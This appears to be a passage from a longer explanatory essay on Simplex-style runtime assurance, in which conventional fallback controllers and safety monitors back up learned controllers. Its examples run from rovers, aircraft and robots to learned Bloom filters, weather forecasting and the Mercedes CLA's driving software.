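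A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the machine would still be recoverable afterwards, and to allow the command if it would. For many machines, engineers can calculate a recoverable region as an ellipsoid, made as large as possible within the limits on speed, temperature and so on. Where nobody has a precise model, as in some chemical processes, they may have to find the region by experiment.

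The 2001 paper also explains why the backup should be simple rather than merely different. Sha assumes that a program's reliability is

*R* = e<sup>−*kCt*/*E*</sup>,

where *C* is its complexity, *E* the effort spent on it, *t* the running time and *k* a constant. Suppose a budget would produce one program with a reliability of 0.90. If three teams share the budget and write a program each, every program has a reliability of only 0.73, and a majority vote among them is right 82 per cent of the time. The single program is better. At a reliability of 0.99 the result reverses, and the vote reaches 0.997, but only if the three programs fail independently, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Reducing *C* for one small part that covers the critical functions avoids both problems.

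Sha's example of a system in service is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its backup is a simpler controller based on control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under Sha's principle, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits where the simpler one could fly it. Neither is a learned controller, although Foo's slides already list neural networks among the technologies that could serve as the primary controller.

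The 777's fallback controller uses control laws that had already served as the main ones on the 747, so it began with far better evidence behind it than a newly written controller would have had. Little is added to that evidence while the normal controller is flying.

### Neural Simplex hands control back

In early Simplex systems, the primary controller stayed out of action after a hand-over until somebody re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) presents a version that retrains the learned controller while the fallback is in charge and automatically returns control to it.

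If the monitor returned control to the learned controller as soon as the machine was recoverable again, the two controllers might alternate several times a second. Phan and colleagues therefore require a wider margin for the return. They tested this on a simulated rover that crosses a field of obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 metres to stop from top speed. It must also stay 0.2 metres from obstacles, plus a centimetre to allow for gaps between its sensor beams. At top speed, the monitor switches to the fallback controller if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It switches back only when there is no obstacle within 0.81 metres.

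The fallback stops the rover, turns it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives until there is enough room. Meanwhile, the network keeps computing commands that the rover does not carry out. The retraining software simulates each command for one cycle and penalizes it heavily if it would have triggered another handover. The software does not use the fallback's commands as training examples, because a network that learned to copy the fallback might also copy its poor performance.

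Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The monitor handed control to the fallback in 456 of these runs, and the fallback drove for about two hours of simulated time in total, an average of roughly 16 seconds per affected run. They then tested successive versions of the network without the fallback from 1,000 other starting points, ending a run when the monitor would have handed over.

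| Outcome in 1,000 test runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-over needed | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Target reached | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Retraining helped much more than continuing the original training for another three million steps. But the twelve obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so these results are weak evidence of how often the rover would need its fallback in an unfamiliar field.

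Handovers dropped even more sharply in a second simulation, of an artificial pancreas, which controls an insulin pump for a person with diabetes. Insulin can't be taken back once delivered, so the fallback can only stop the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and the monitor switched to the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

Retraining therefore makes the fallback necessary less often. The rover needed its fallback in one run out of ten at the start and in fewer than one out of a hundred at the end. That is an improvement, but a fault in the fallback would now go unnoticed for about twelve times as many runs.

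### Black-Box Simplex stores a plan

In the designs so far, engineers have to prove in advance that the fallback works everywhere in the recoverable region. For a group of aircraft or robots, this can be as hard as proving the learned controller safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking individual plans while the system runs.

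In every cycle, the primary proposes its next command. The fallback controller then plans further commands that should bring the machine from there to a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside or aircraft circling on paths that never cross. The monitor simulates the whole plan, which consists of the primary's command followed by the fallback's. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and sends the primary's command to the machine. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and continues with the plan it stored earlier.

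The machine therefore always has a plan that the monitor has already checked. The safety argument is the same as before, with the stored plan in place of the verified fallback. The machine must start with one safe plan, and the monitor's model must still be right, but the fallback can sometimes give bad answers without making the machine unsafe.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters that start evenly spaced on a large circle and fly towards the opposite side. To avoid collisions, they used neural networks that other researchers had trained to advise one aircraft about one intruder. When three aircraft relied on these networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, kept three aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart and fifteen at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

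The design also interfered less. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart by sending them on wide detours. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft flew more directly and passed 1,600 feet apart. The monitor presumably predicted their movements with the same model the simulation used, so the test could not show what would happen if that model were wrong.

This experiment reverses the usual roles. The primary controller is a conventional autopilot that flies towards a given point, and the fallback is the learned part. The result supports the claim that the monitor can make up for an unreliable fallback, but the experiment does not test a conventional backup for a learned controller.

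In another simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle in the same way. The monitor rejected ten plans and used stored ones instead. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

The fallback in this design produces a plan in every cycle. If it stopped, the monitor would have nothing new to approve, and the primary would lose control within one cycle. Normal operation therefore depends on the fallback as long as the monitor stays in place. If an owner removed both, the machine would run as before, or faster. The routine work also exercises only the fallback's planning, because the later commands in a plan reach the machine only after a rejection.

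### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

F-16s have carried a Simplex-type system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since autumn 2014. It takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Auto GCAS backs up a human pilot rather than a learned controller, but it is a useful example because it has been tested in real emergencies.

Its fallback manoeuvre is always to roll the aircraft until its wings are level and then pull up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take from the aircraft's present position and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path is about to meet the terrain, the system starts the manoeuvre, and it gives control back once the aircraft is clear.

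Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They had a practical reason for this order, since one pilot said during development that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In the cost rule, each false alarm adds to *K*, the cost of keeping the backup, and here the pilots who experience the false alarms can turn the backup off themselves.

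To find out how late the system could wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start the recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers counted an automatic recovery as a nuisance only if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and pilots can select a mode with smaller margins for low flying.

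Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98 per cent. If this means that the system succeeds in 98 of 100 emergencies, it is far below the standard for an airliner's flight controls, but the relevant comparison for an unconscious pilot is with having no backup.

Auto GCAS is a standby backup. An F-16 flies just as well without it, and most flights end without a recovery. But some of what it needs is in constant use. Its recovery manoeuvre moves the same control surfaces as the pilot does, and its software makes predictions throughout the flight.

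### A delivery robot with a cautious fallback

More recent experiments show more clearly how much a conventional fallback reduces a learned controller's performance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of a planned path, as it would on a pavement 2 metres wide. The primary controller is a neural network. The fallback steers towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s, half the robot's top speed.

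The team simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting positions on each of 100 random paths to find the recoverable region. Within the region they chose, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. After a hand-over, the fallback keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest time the robot took to settle back onto the path.

They then compared eight controllers in 480 simulated drives, including some with a deliberately undertrained network. These are results from a track with sharp corners:

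| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained network with fallback | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained network with fallback | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Another conventional controller, regulated pure pursuit | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

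With the fallback, both networks kept the robot within the 1-metre limit, which neither could do alone. But the robot's deviation reached 0.936 metres, well above the predicted maximum of 0.681, because the random paths had not included corners as sharp as those on the track. The robot stayed within the limit by 6 centimetres because of a margin that the analysis had not shown to be necessary.

With the fallback attached, the fully trained network was hardly faster than the fallback by itself, and it strayed further. The likely reason is that once the fallback takes over, it must keep control for at least 12.45 seconds, in which the robot covers about 6 metres. The straight sections of the track are only 7.5 or 10 metres long, so after taking over at one corner the fallback would drive most of the way to the next. Regulated pure pursuit, which has no neural network, was almost twice as fast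 as either combination and also stayed within the limit.

On a gently curving track, the fully trained network averaged 0.544 m/s alone and 0.543 m/s with the fallback attached. Jäger and colleagues infer that the monitor did not need to hand control to the fallback there. On the other track, the same fallback seems to have done most of the driving.

### A pendulum and a rover

Jäger and colleagues focused mainly on when to hand over. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, worked on protecting the fallback from the software around the learned controller. Neural networks usually run on large, general-purpose software that attackers can break into and that sometimes responds late. The team divided one computer chip into two isolated parts, the first for the network and the second for the fallback and monitor, and only the second part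 can move the machine.

In the first experiment on physical equipment, a network balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. A monitor computes an instability index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The monitor switches control to the fallback when the index reaches 1 or the network's command is late. It switches back to the network when the index falls to 0.1. After a hard push to the pendulum, the network began to lose control of it, the fallback steadied it, and the network then resumed.

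The pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.976 milliseconds. Because this left so little time, Nesti and colleagues omitted the monitor's prediction of the next state, so the monitor reacts to the current one. They acknowledge that guaranteeing stability would require the prediction. They relied on their estimate of the recoverable region being much smaller than the true region, and the pendulum never escaped in their tests.

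The second experiment used a rover in a corridor about 2 metres wide, with a laser scanner to measure distances. As an obstacle gets closer, the fallback first limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. The network's own commands never exceed 1 m/s. In a normal run of about 20 metres, the rover reached the end without a safety stop, and the speed limits had no effect. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the fallback triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover weaved, and the fallback slowed it repeatedly near the walls. The rover still finished the course without a collision.

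The team made the safety zones at the rover's sides narrower than the ones in front, because wider side zones would have stopped it too often in the corridor when nothing was wrong. They considered this compromise acceptable because the network drives slowly.

### Systems built on foundation models

The machines in these experiments have simple tasks, and their engineers can define what counts as safe in a line or two. Defining safety is harder for systems that use *foundation models*, large general-purpose networks that can interpret camera images, follow written instructions and plan. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for such systems. It grew out of a seminar on testing and verification, and it proposes methods but reports no experiments.

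The agenda keeps Simplex as the final safeguard while the system is running. A foundation model may propose actions, but it can carry them out only while a monitor confirms that the conditions for safe operation still hold. Otherwise, a verified controller takes over and brakes, hovers or aborts the mission. For smaller problems, the monitor may reject or modify a single action and leave the model in control.

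Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that much is missing. A monitor for a braking car compares two distances, but a monitor for a drone that must "select a safe landing site" needs a definition of safe that covers terrain, people and weather. Engineers can set some of its thresholds by testing, such as how uncertain the model may be before the fallback takes over. Zheng and colleagues warn that these thresholds are evidence about past behaviour, not a guarantee. In these systems, a proof like the one for the braking car would therefore cover only the part of the task that engineers have managed to specify.

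### How much use each fallback gets

The published figures on hand-overs are patchy and come mostly from simulations, but they differ widely.

| System | Reported hand-overs | What the fallback does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Simplex rover | 456 of 10,000 runs during retraining | Nothing |
| Neural Simplex pancreas | 250 of the first 400 runs, then none in 9,600 | Nothing |
| Black-Box Simplex, twelve robots | 10 rejected plans in one run | Makes a plan in every cycle |
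| Delivery robot, curving track | Apparently none | Nothing |
| Delivery robot, sharp corners | Frequent, to judge by the speed | Nothing |
| Corridor rover | No safety stop in a normal run | Applies speed limits that rarely matter |
| Auto GCAS | Only in emergencies | Predicts its manoeuvre throughout the flight |

Most of these fallbacks are standby backups. The exception is Black-Box Simplex, whose fallback does half of its job routinely. Other designs go further by having the conventional part contribute to every command or help train the network.

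The delivery robot's fallback often takes over at sharp corners, but these hand-overs are not routine work, because they happen only when the network fails. The owner has good reason to improve the network. By analogy with Krakauer and Nowak's condition for standby genes, a spare with no job of its own lasts only while the primary fails often enough. Each round of retraining makes the fallback look less necessary, although a rare failure may be just as dangerous as before.

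Engineers can also test the hand-over deliberately, as nuclear operators test their backup generators. The requirements for Auto GCAS include a way for the pilot to start the recovery manually, so a crew can try it at a safe height. Sha's group put an experiment called the Telelab on the web, where visitors could upload their own control software for a real pendulum, even with deliberate bugs, and watch the fallback take over.

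## Learned systems whose conventional part works all the time

In the Simplex architecture, the conventional part usually takes over only when the learned part goes wrong. Engineers have also built systems that use the conventional part routinely, to handle cases the learned part misses, contribute to every command, train the learned part or supply its input.

Any of these jobs can make the conventional part necessary in normal operation, but it is a backup only if it can also take over without the learned part. Some conventional parts meet only one of these conditions. Both conditions come from the comparison with metro wheels, not from the engineers who designed these systems.

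### Covering the cases a model misses

Programs often need to check whether an item belongs to a large set. A browser, for example, might compare each web address with a list of dangerous sites. Storing the whole list takes a lot of space, so programmers often use a *Bloom filter*, which Burton Bloom described in 1970.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, or *key*, the program runs several fixed calculations that turn the key into scattered positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a key, it repeats the calculations and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the key cannot be in the set. If all of them are 1, the program treats the key as present, although other keys may have set those bits. The filter therefore gives some false positives but never misses a stored key.

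For a false-positive rate *ε*, the best arrangement needs

−ln *ε* / (ln 2)²

bits per key. At 1 per cent that is about 9.6 bits, so a million keys need about 9.6 million bits.

Kraska, Beutel and colleagues proposed a learned version in *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2018). If dangerous addresses tend to look alike, a small model can recognise many of them without storing them. The model will miss some, so the program stores those in an ordinary Bloom filter, usually called the backup filter. Each lookup goes to the model first, and any address the model doesn't flag goes on to the backup filter.

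Suppose the model recognises 60 per cent of the million keys and wrongly accepts 0.5 per cent of other items. To keep the total rate of wrong acceptances at 1 per cent, the backup filter can wrongly accept about another 0.5 per cent, which takes 11 bits per key. It needs about 4.4 million bits to hold the 400,000 keys that the model misses. The learned version saves space only if the model is smaller than the remaining 5.2 million bits, or about 650 kilobytes.

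| Arrangement | Stored keys missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Model and backup filter together | None | 1% |
| Model alone | 400,000 | 0.5% |
| Backup filter alone | 600,000 | 0.5% |
| All million keys squeezed into the backup filter's 4.4 million bits | None | 12% |

Without the backup filter, the program would treat 400,000 dangerous sites as safe. The filter covers these individual misses by the model, but despite its name, it cannot take over if the whole model fails, because it does not hold the other 600,000 keys. Rebuilding it to hold them too would require either twice the space or a much higher rate of false positives.

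That weakness is also why the learned version is smaller. An ordinary filter for all million keys could do the whole job without the model, but the learned version's conventional part has been cut down to the routine work, like a steel wheel too weak to hold up a car.

Kraska and colleagues tested the idea on 1.7 million web addresses that Google had flagged as unsafe. An ordinary filter with a false positive rate of 1 per cent took 2.04 megabytes. A 0.026-megabyte model missed 55 per cent of the addresses, but together with a backup filter to catch those, it took 1.31 megabytes, 36 per cent less than the ordinary filter. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent required a stricter threshold for flagging addresses, so the model missed 76 per cent of them and the saving fell to 15 per cent.

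The backup filter also can't correct the model's false positives, because items the model accepts never reach it. Michael Mitzenmacher, a computer scientist at Harvard, pointed out in 2018 that a learned filter's false-positive rate therefore depends on what people look up. If the lookups changed so that the model wrongly accepted 5 per cent of them, the total would rise to about 5.5 per cent, and even a perfect backup filter couldn't bring it below 5 per cent. The learned filter would still never miss a stored key, a guarantee that comes entirely from the conventional part.

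### Contributing to every command

In *residual policy learning*, a network adds a correction to each command from a conventional controller. If the machine's state is *x*, the conventional controller's command is *b*(*x*) and the network's correction is *f*(*x*), the machine receives

*u* = *b*(*x*) + *f*(*x*).

Two groups published the idea in December 2018. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues set the network's last layer to zero before training, so the robot at first behaved exactly as its conventional controller would. The network then improved by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In six simulated robot tasks, the combination did better than the conventional controllers alone. In the hardest tasks, a network trained without a conventional controller made little progress. Johannink, Bahl and colleagues used the same approach on a real robot arm, which learned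 to fit a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over.

The network's correction only works when added to the conventional controller's command. Suppose the controller moves a robot's hand left at 10 centimetres a second and the network adds 1 centimetre a second to the right, so that the hand moves left at 9. Without the controller, the hand would drift slowly to the right. Without the network, it would move left at 10, which is close to the correct speed. The system therefore needs the conventional controller in normal operation, and the controller can take over as soon as somebody sets the correction to zero.

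The conventional controller would take over with all its old faults, though, so if it could not do the task before engineers added the network, it still could not. The network may also have moved the robot into a state the controller cannot recover from, because the method has no Simplex-style monitor. Engineers can reduce that risk by capping the network's correction and checking that the controller can handle any disturbance up to the cap.

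Routine work tests the conventional controller more thoroughly than passing through a track switch tests a steel wheel, because the controller is already computing commands, which is most of what it would do in an emergency. But a network that keeps learning could gradually compensate for a fault in the controller, such as a badly calibrated sensor, and hide the fault until the network was turned off.

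The routine work is also easy to move. Engineers can record what the pair does together and train a single network to imitate it, a standard technique called distillation. If the network imitates the pair well enough, they can drop the conventional controller without changing any hardware. *S* in the cost rule would then be little more than the price of a training run and some tests.

Orca, a system for controlling internet traffic, gives its conventional part a more independent role. A computer sending data must limit how much is in transit and not yet acknowledged by the receiver, and this limit is called the *congestion window*. If it is too small, some of the connection's capacity goes unused, and if it is too large, data piles up in queues and some is lost. Most Linux computers set the window with a conventional method called Cubic, which raises it along a fixed curve and cuts it by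 30 per cent when data is lost.

Abbasloo, Yen and Chao, in *Classic Meets Modern* (2020), kept Cubic and added a learned agent above it. Cubic adjusts the window whenever an acknowledgement arrives. Every 20 milliseconds or so, the agent uses recent delays, losses and delivery rates to choose a number *α* between −2 and 2, and multiplies the window by 2<sup>*α*</sup>. This can shrink the window to as little as a quarter of its size or enlarge it to as much as four times. Cubic then continues from the new value.

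Without Cubic, the window would stay fixed between the agent's decisions. On a short connection, where an acknowledgement returns in 5 milliseconds, the sender would go about four round trips without adjusting the window. Without the agent, *α* is in effect always 0, so Cubic alone sets the window, as it does on many other connections.

Cubic is the clearest example here of a backup that also does routine work. It normally does nearly the same work as it would if the agent failed, and years of use elsewhere show that it can do the job alone. But Cubic does not protect the connection from a bad agent. If the agent made its largest increase three times in a row, it would multiply the window by 64, and Cubic's 30 per cent cut would reverse little of that. The system still needs a way to detect that the agent is misbehaving and turn it off.

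### Training the learned part

A conventional controller can also teach a learned one. *Real-DRL* (Mao and Cai, 2025) describes a system for machines that learn while operating in the real world, where a mistake during training could cause damage. The learner, called the DRL-Student, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The PHY-Teacher is a controller designed from a physical model of the machine, and it handles only safety-critical functions. The Trigger manages the interaction between the two, acting as a monitor.

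The student normally controls the machine and learns from its own attempts, and the teacher takes over near the safety limits. The student later trains on the teacher's actions as well as its own experience. Dangerous situations are rare in a long record of ordinary operation, so the system takes safety into account when it selects training examples, so that the rare cases still affect what the student learns.

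In Neural Simplex, by contrast, the network never trains on the fallback's commands, because it might copy their flaws. Real-DRL reduces that risk by letting the student learn from two sources. Mao and Cai report that the student learns to be safe first and then to perform well, without anybody scheduling the two stages.

The researchers tested the system on a real four-legged robot, a simulated one and a cart that balances a pole, and they list assured safety as one of its features. That assurance, like the proofs for other Simplex systems, depends on a physical model, in this case the teacher's. The experiments support the claim that one controller can both teach and protect, but engineers understand the physics of these three machines well, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a car in city traffic.

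If engineers removed the teacher during training, the student would lose its examples of how to recover, and the robot would probably fall more often. The teacher's routine work ends when training does. It is then a standby backup, and removing it would not affect normal operation. If the student keeps learning in service, the teacher still provides some examples, but fewer as the student needs to recover less often.

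The teacher could take over, but perhaps only to keep the machine safe. A controller that handles only safety-critical functions might keep a robot upright without getting it to its destination.

### Supplying the input for weather forecasts

Weather forecasting has a much larger conventional part. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves most of Europe's national weather services, has predicted the weather for decades by solving physical equations for the atmosphere. In February 2025 it also began issuing regular forecasts from a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

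Both kinds of forecast need a complete estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Observations alone do not provide this, because they are unevenly spread and many satellites measure radiation, not temperature or wind directly. ECMWF therefore combines the observations with a short forecast from its physics-based model to produce the estimate, which is called the *analysis*.

A simplified example with one temperature shows the principle. Suppose the short forecast is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 0.5 degrees. Weighting each by one over its squared error gives

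(1 × 10 + 4 × 12) / (1 + 4) = 11.6 °C.

ECMWF does this for millions of quantities together. It searches for the starting state that makes a several-hour run of the physics-based model best match both the earlier forecast and all the observations from those hours. ECMWF therefore needs the model both to make that short forecast and to connect observations taken at different times.

AIFS takes the analysis for the present and the one for six hours earlier, and predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead. It then uses its prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. When AIFS entered service, ECMWF reported that it was up to 20 per cent better than the physics-based model on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. This comparison excludes the energy used to produce the analysis, which both models need.

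The physics-based model also helped to train AIFS. Most of the training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced by combining old observations with an earlier version of the same model.

AIFS relies on ECMWF's conventional model in normal operation, because it starts from an analysis made with that model. If AIFS broke down, forecasters could use the physics-based forecast, which ECMWF still issues every day, though it takes more computing to produce. Both forecasts start from the same analysis, so a serious error there would spoil them both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, because one fault disables the primary and the backup at once.

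The analysis also protects only part of the physics-based model, because it needs forecasts that cover several hours, not ten days. A weather service short of money could run the model only for the analysis and rely on learned forecasts for everything beyond the first day. The routine work would go on as before, but nobody would know how good the model's long forecasts still were. This possibility follows from how the system works, but ECMWF has not announced such a plan.

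Researchers are also trying to do without the analysis. ECMWF's GraphDOP, described by Alexe and colleagues in December 2024, learns from observations and starts its forecasts from them, with no physics-based analysis at either stage. It produced useful forecasts up to five days ahead. Aardvark Weather, which Allen, Markou and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, also starts from observations, and it beat an operational American forecast on several variables. But its grid was coarse, with points about 165 kilometres apart at the equator. It also learned partly from ERA5, so its training still depended on a physics-based model, although its daily forecasts did not.

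In August 2025, researchers at Microsoft described Huracan, which makes a set of forecasts from observations to show the range of possible weather. It matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based equivalent on about 75 per cent of the combinations of variable and forecast length that they compared. This result suggests that the conventional analysis could lose its routine work within a few years. At the start of 2026, though, the learned forecasts that weather services issued every day still generally began from one. Even if a research system is accurate on past data, its developers still have to show that it copes when a satellite fails or a new instrument replaces an old one.

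### Two driving systems in the Mercedes CLA

The Mercedes-Benz CLA has two complete driving systems, one learned and one conventional. Both are part of MB.Drive Assist Pro, which follows a navigation route through city traffic while the driver supervises. According to Quartz, NVIDIA built the driving, parking and active safety software with help from Mercedes. In China, Mercedes works with a local company, Momenta, so what follows may not apply to cars there.

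La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* in October 2026 that the system was already available in China and North America. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich were due to try it by the end of the year. It remains a Level 2 system on the standard scale of driving automation, so the driver is responsible throughout and must be ready to take over.

NVIDIA's announcement of the car's software describes an "end-to-end" learned system for the core driving and a parallel classical system for safety. The learned system is a network that takes in camera images and produces a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. The classical system has components that recognise objects, predict how those objects will move and plan a path. Engineers can test each component separately against ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard.

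A system described as "classical" may still use machine learning. In *I Tried Mercedes' Answer To Tesla Full Self-Driving*, Lucas Bolster, who manages automated driving at Mercedes, described the arrangement to George as two AI models running in parallel. The classical system may well use neural networks to recognise cars and pedestrians and conventional rules to decide how to respond to them.

Nearly all public information about how the two systems interact comes from the makers' own staff. Journalists have ridden in the car, but a passenger cannot see which system produced the path.

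### How the car chooses a path

Ralf Herrtwich, a senior director of automotive software at NVIDIA, told the trade newsletter DVN (2026) that the network proposes paths the classical software would never have come up with, and that the classical software acts as a filter, determining whether each path is safe to drive. Xinzhou Wu, who heads NVIDIA's automotive business, gave a similar account in The Verge's *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026), adding that the car compares the two systems' trajectories for each new set of sensor data.

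Other descriptions suggest that the car chooses between paths from the two systems. Sarah Tariq, a vice-president at NVIDIA, said during a demonstration that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the network's, according to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026). In September 2026 her colleague Matt Cragun told a conference in Japan that an "arbitration layer" evaluates both systems' paths and selects one, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). He was describing NVIDIA's newer Thor computer, not the Orin chip in the CLA.

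TechInformed (2026) reported from a trade show in January that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described a "policy and safety evaluator" that returns the car to the simpler system when confidence is low. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists this evaluator separately from the classical software.

These accounts could all describe parts of one process. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief shows the learned system's plan and a set of safety guardrails. Either a validated version of that plan or a "fallback plan" then goes to the controls. The fallback plan appears to come from the classical system. That would make the design similar to Black-Box Simplex, which also checks each proposed plan and keeps another ready.

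The details affect how much routine work the classical system does. If it compares complete paths at every frame, it has to plan one each time, so its planner runs constantly. If it only checks the network's path for collisions, its planner could be idle for long periods. And if the decision depends mainly on the network's confidence, the car is least protected when the network is confident and wrong. Huang gave a good reason not to depend on confidence alone. During a drive described in *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* (Hawkins, 2026), he called the classical system essential because "we don't know what it can't do", meaning the learned model.

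Herrtwich gave DVN the only public figure for how often the filter acts, and it is a manager's working assumption rather than a measurement. He assumes that the filter rejects perhaps 2 per cent of the network's output, and he expects this to fall to 0.2 per cent after a few more versions. He did not say what unit the percentage counts. If the car checked ten paths a second and rejected 2 per cent of them, the classical system would intervene every five seconds on average. If he meant 2 per cent of journeys, it would intervene on one journey in fifty.

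A filter also cannot make the car drive well. In heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++*, Mercedes's head of active safety says the system made the right decision 90 per cent of the time in a test in Stuttgart. In the other 10 per cent, the driver would have had to intervene. This was a pre-production version, and many of those errors may have been harmless, such as waiting too long or picking the wrong lane. But the figure is for the whole car, presumably with the classical system running, so many poor decisions got past the check. In Berlin about a year later, La Rocco's test car turned right a little too briskly and a cyclist had to swerve slightly around it.

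### Emergency braking and other everyday jobs

The classical system would be doing routine work if the car needed it even when the network made no mistakes. Enforcing traffic rules might qualify. Ali Kani, another NVIDIA vice-president, gave the technology writer Ksenia Se the example of a junction where drivers may not turn right on a red light. The network may find a gap in the traffic and propose the turn, and the classical system blocks it. Carmakers can adjust such rules for each country. This is useful, but it consists of correcting the network, so the classical system has less to do as the network learns the rules.

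Emergency braking is a stronger candidate, because it has to work even when a person is driving with the assistant off. The European Union requires it on all new cars. If the classical system performs it, Mercedes would need that system or a replacement to sell the car there.

The evidence that the conventional part works all the time is suggestive but incomplete. Self Driving Cars 360, which appears to repeat NVIDIA's own text, describes a layer of rule-based functions as guardrails for AI. These functions include automatic emergency braking, lane departure warnings, blind-spot monitoring and collision warnings. A press release from NVIDIA (2026) also describes an "active safety stack" that provides the guardrails for learned driving. If both are accurate, the same software brakes when a human driver is distracted and restrains the network when it is driving.

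Both texts concern Halos OS, a general platform that NVIDIA announced in March 2026, when the CLA's software was finished or nearly finished. NVIDIA's product page for the driving software lists emergency braking and evasive steering without assigning them to either system. The CLA also won a top award from Euro NCAP, an independent crash-testing body, and NVIDIA notes that the tests cover emergency braking and lane-keeping. The award is good evidence that the car brakes well in an emergency, but the testers do not assess which software is responsible.

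According to Spyrosoft, a software company that works with NVIDIA's platform, the classical system also builds a detailed map of lanes and traffic rules from the camera images as the car drives. If the network used that map, removing the classical system would deprive it of an input, much as AIFS would lose its analysis. Spyrosoft does not say that the network uses the map, and NVIDIA describes a network that goes straight from images to a path, which suggests that it does not need the map.

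So the learned system could probably still drive the car down an ordinary street if somebody disabled the classical one. The car would certainly lose the check on each path, and it might lose emergency braking too. The CLA depends on its classical system less directly than a metro train depends on its steel wheels.

### Whether the classical system could drive alone

Herrtwich says the classical system, which NVIDIA already had from earlier work, can produce a safe path by itself. He told DVN that it always drives correctly but not always comfortably. If so, it is a much more complete backup than the small filter in a learned Bloom filter. However, the claim comes from the system's maker, and no published test shows the CLA completing a city route on the classical system alone.

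The fallback may also react more slowly. Wu told The Verge that a classical system usually takes several hundred milliseconds to get from sensor data to a path, whereas the network takes less than 100. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and 4.2 metres in 300. A fallback that responds later needs a larger safety margin, as in the braking example.

In the CLA, the two systems also share a single Orin chip and one set of cameras and radars. If the chip fails, neither system can drive, and the person behind the wheel is the only backup. Herrtwich said that the main step from supervised driving to driverless cars is to add enough redundancy for the car to keep going after such a failure. NVIDIA's design for driverless cars has two of its newer Thor computers and adds lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

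NVIDIA has not always presented the classical approach as necessary. In the 2025 announcement *NVIDIA DRIVE Full-Stack Autonomous Vehicle Software Rolls Out*, Wu wrote that the learned software eliminated "the need for predefined rules or traditional modular pipelines". Magnus Östberg, Mercedes's chief software officer, similarly said in Ars Technica's *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes' advanced new driver assist* that the CLA's driving system was no longer rule-based. Yet the same article describes a rule-based guardrail that catches the network's mistakes before the car follows them. These statements are consistent if the rules no longer do the main driving but still check the network's output.

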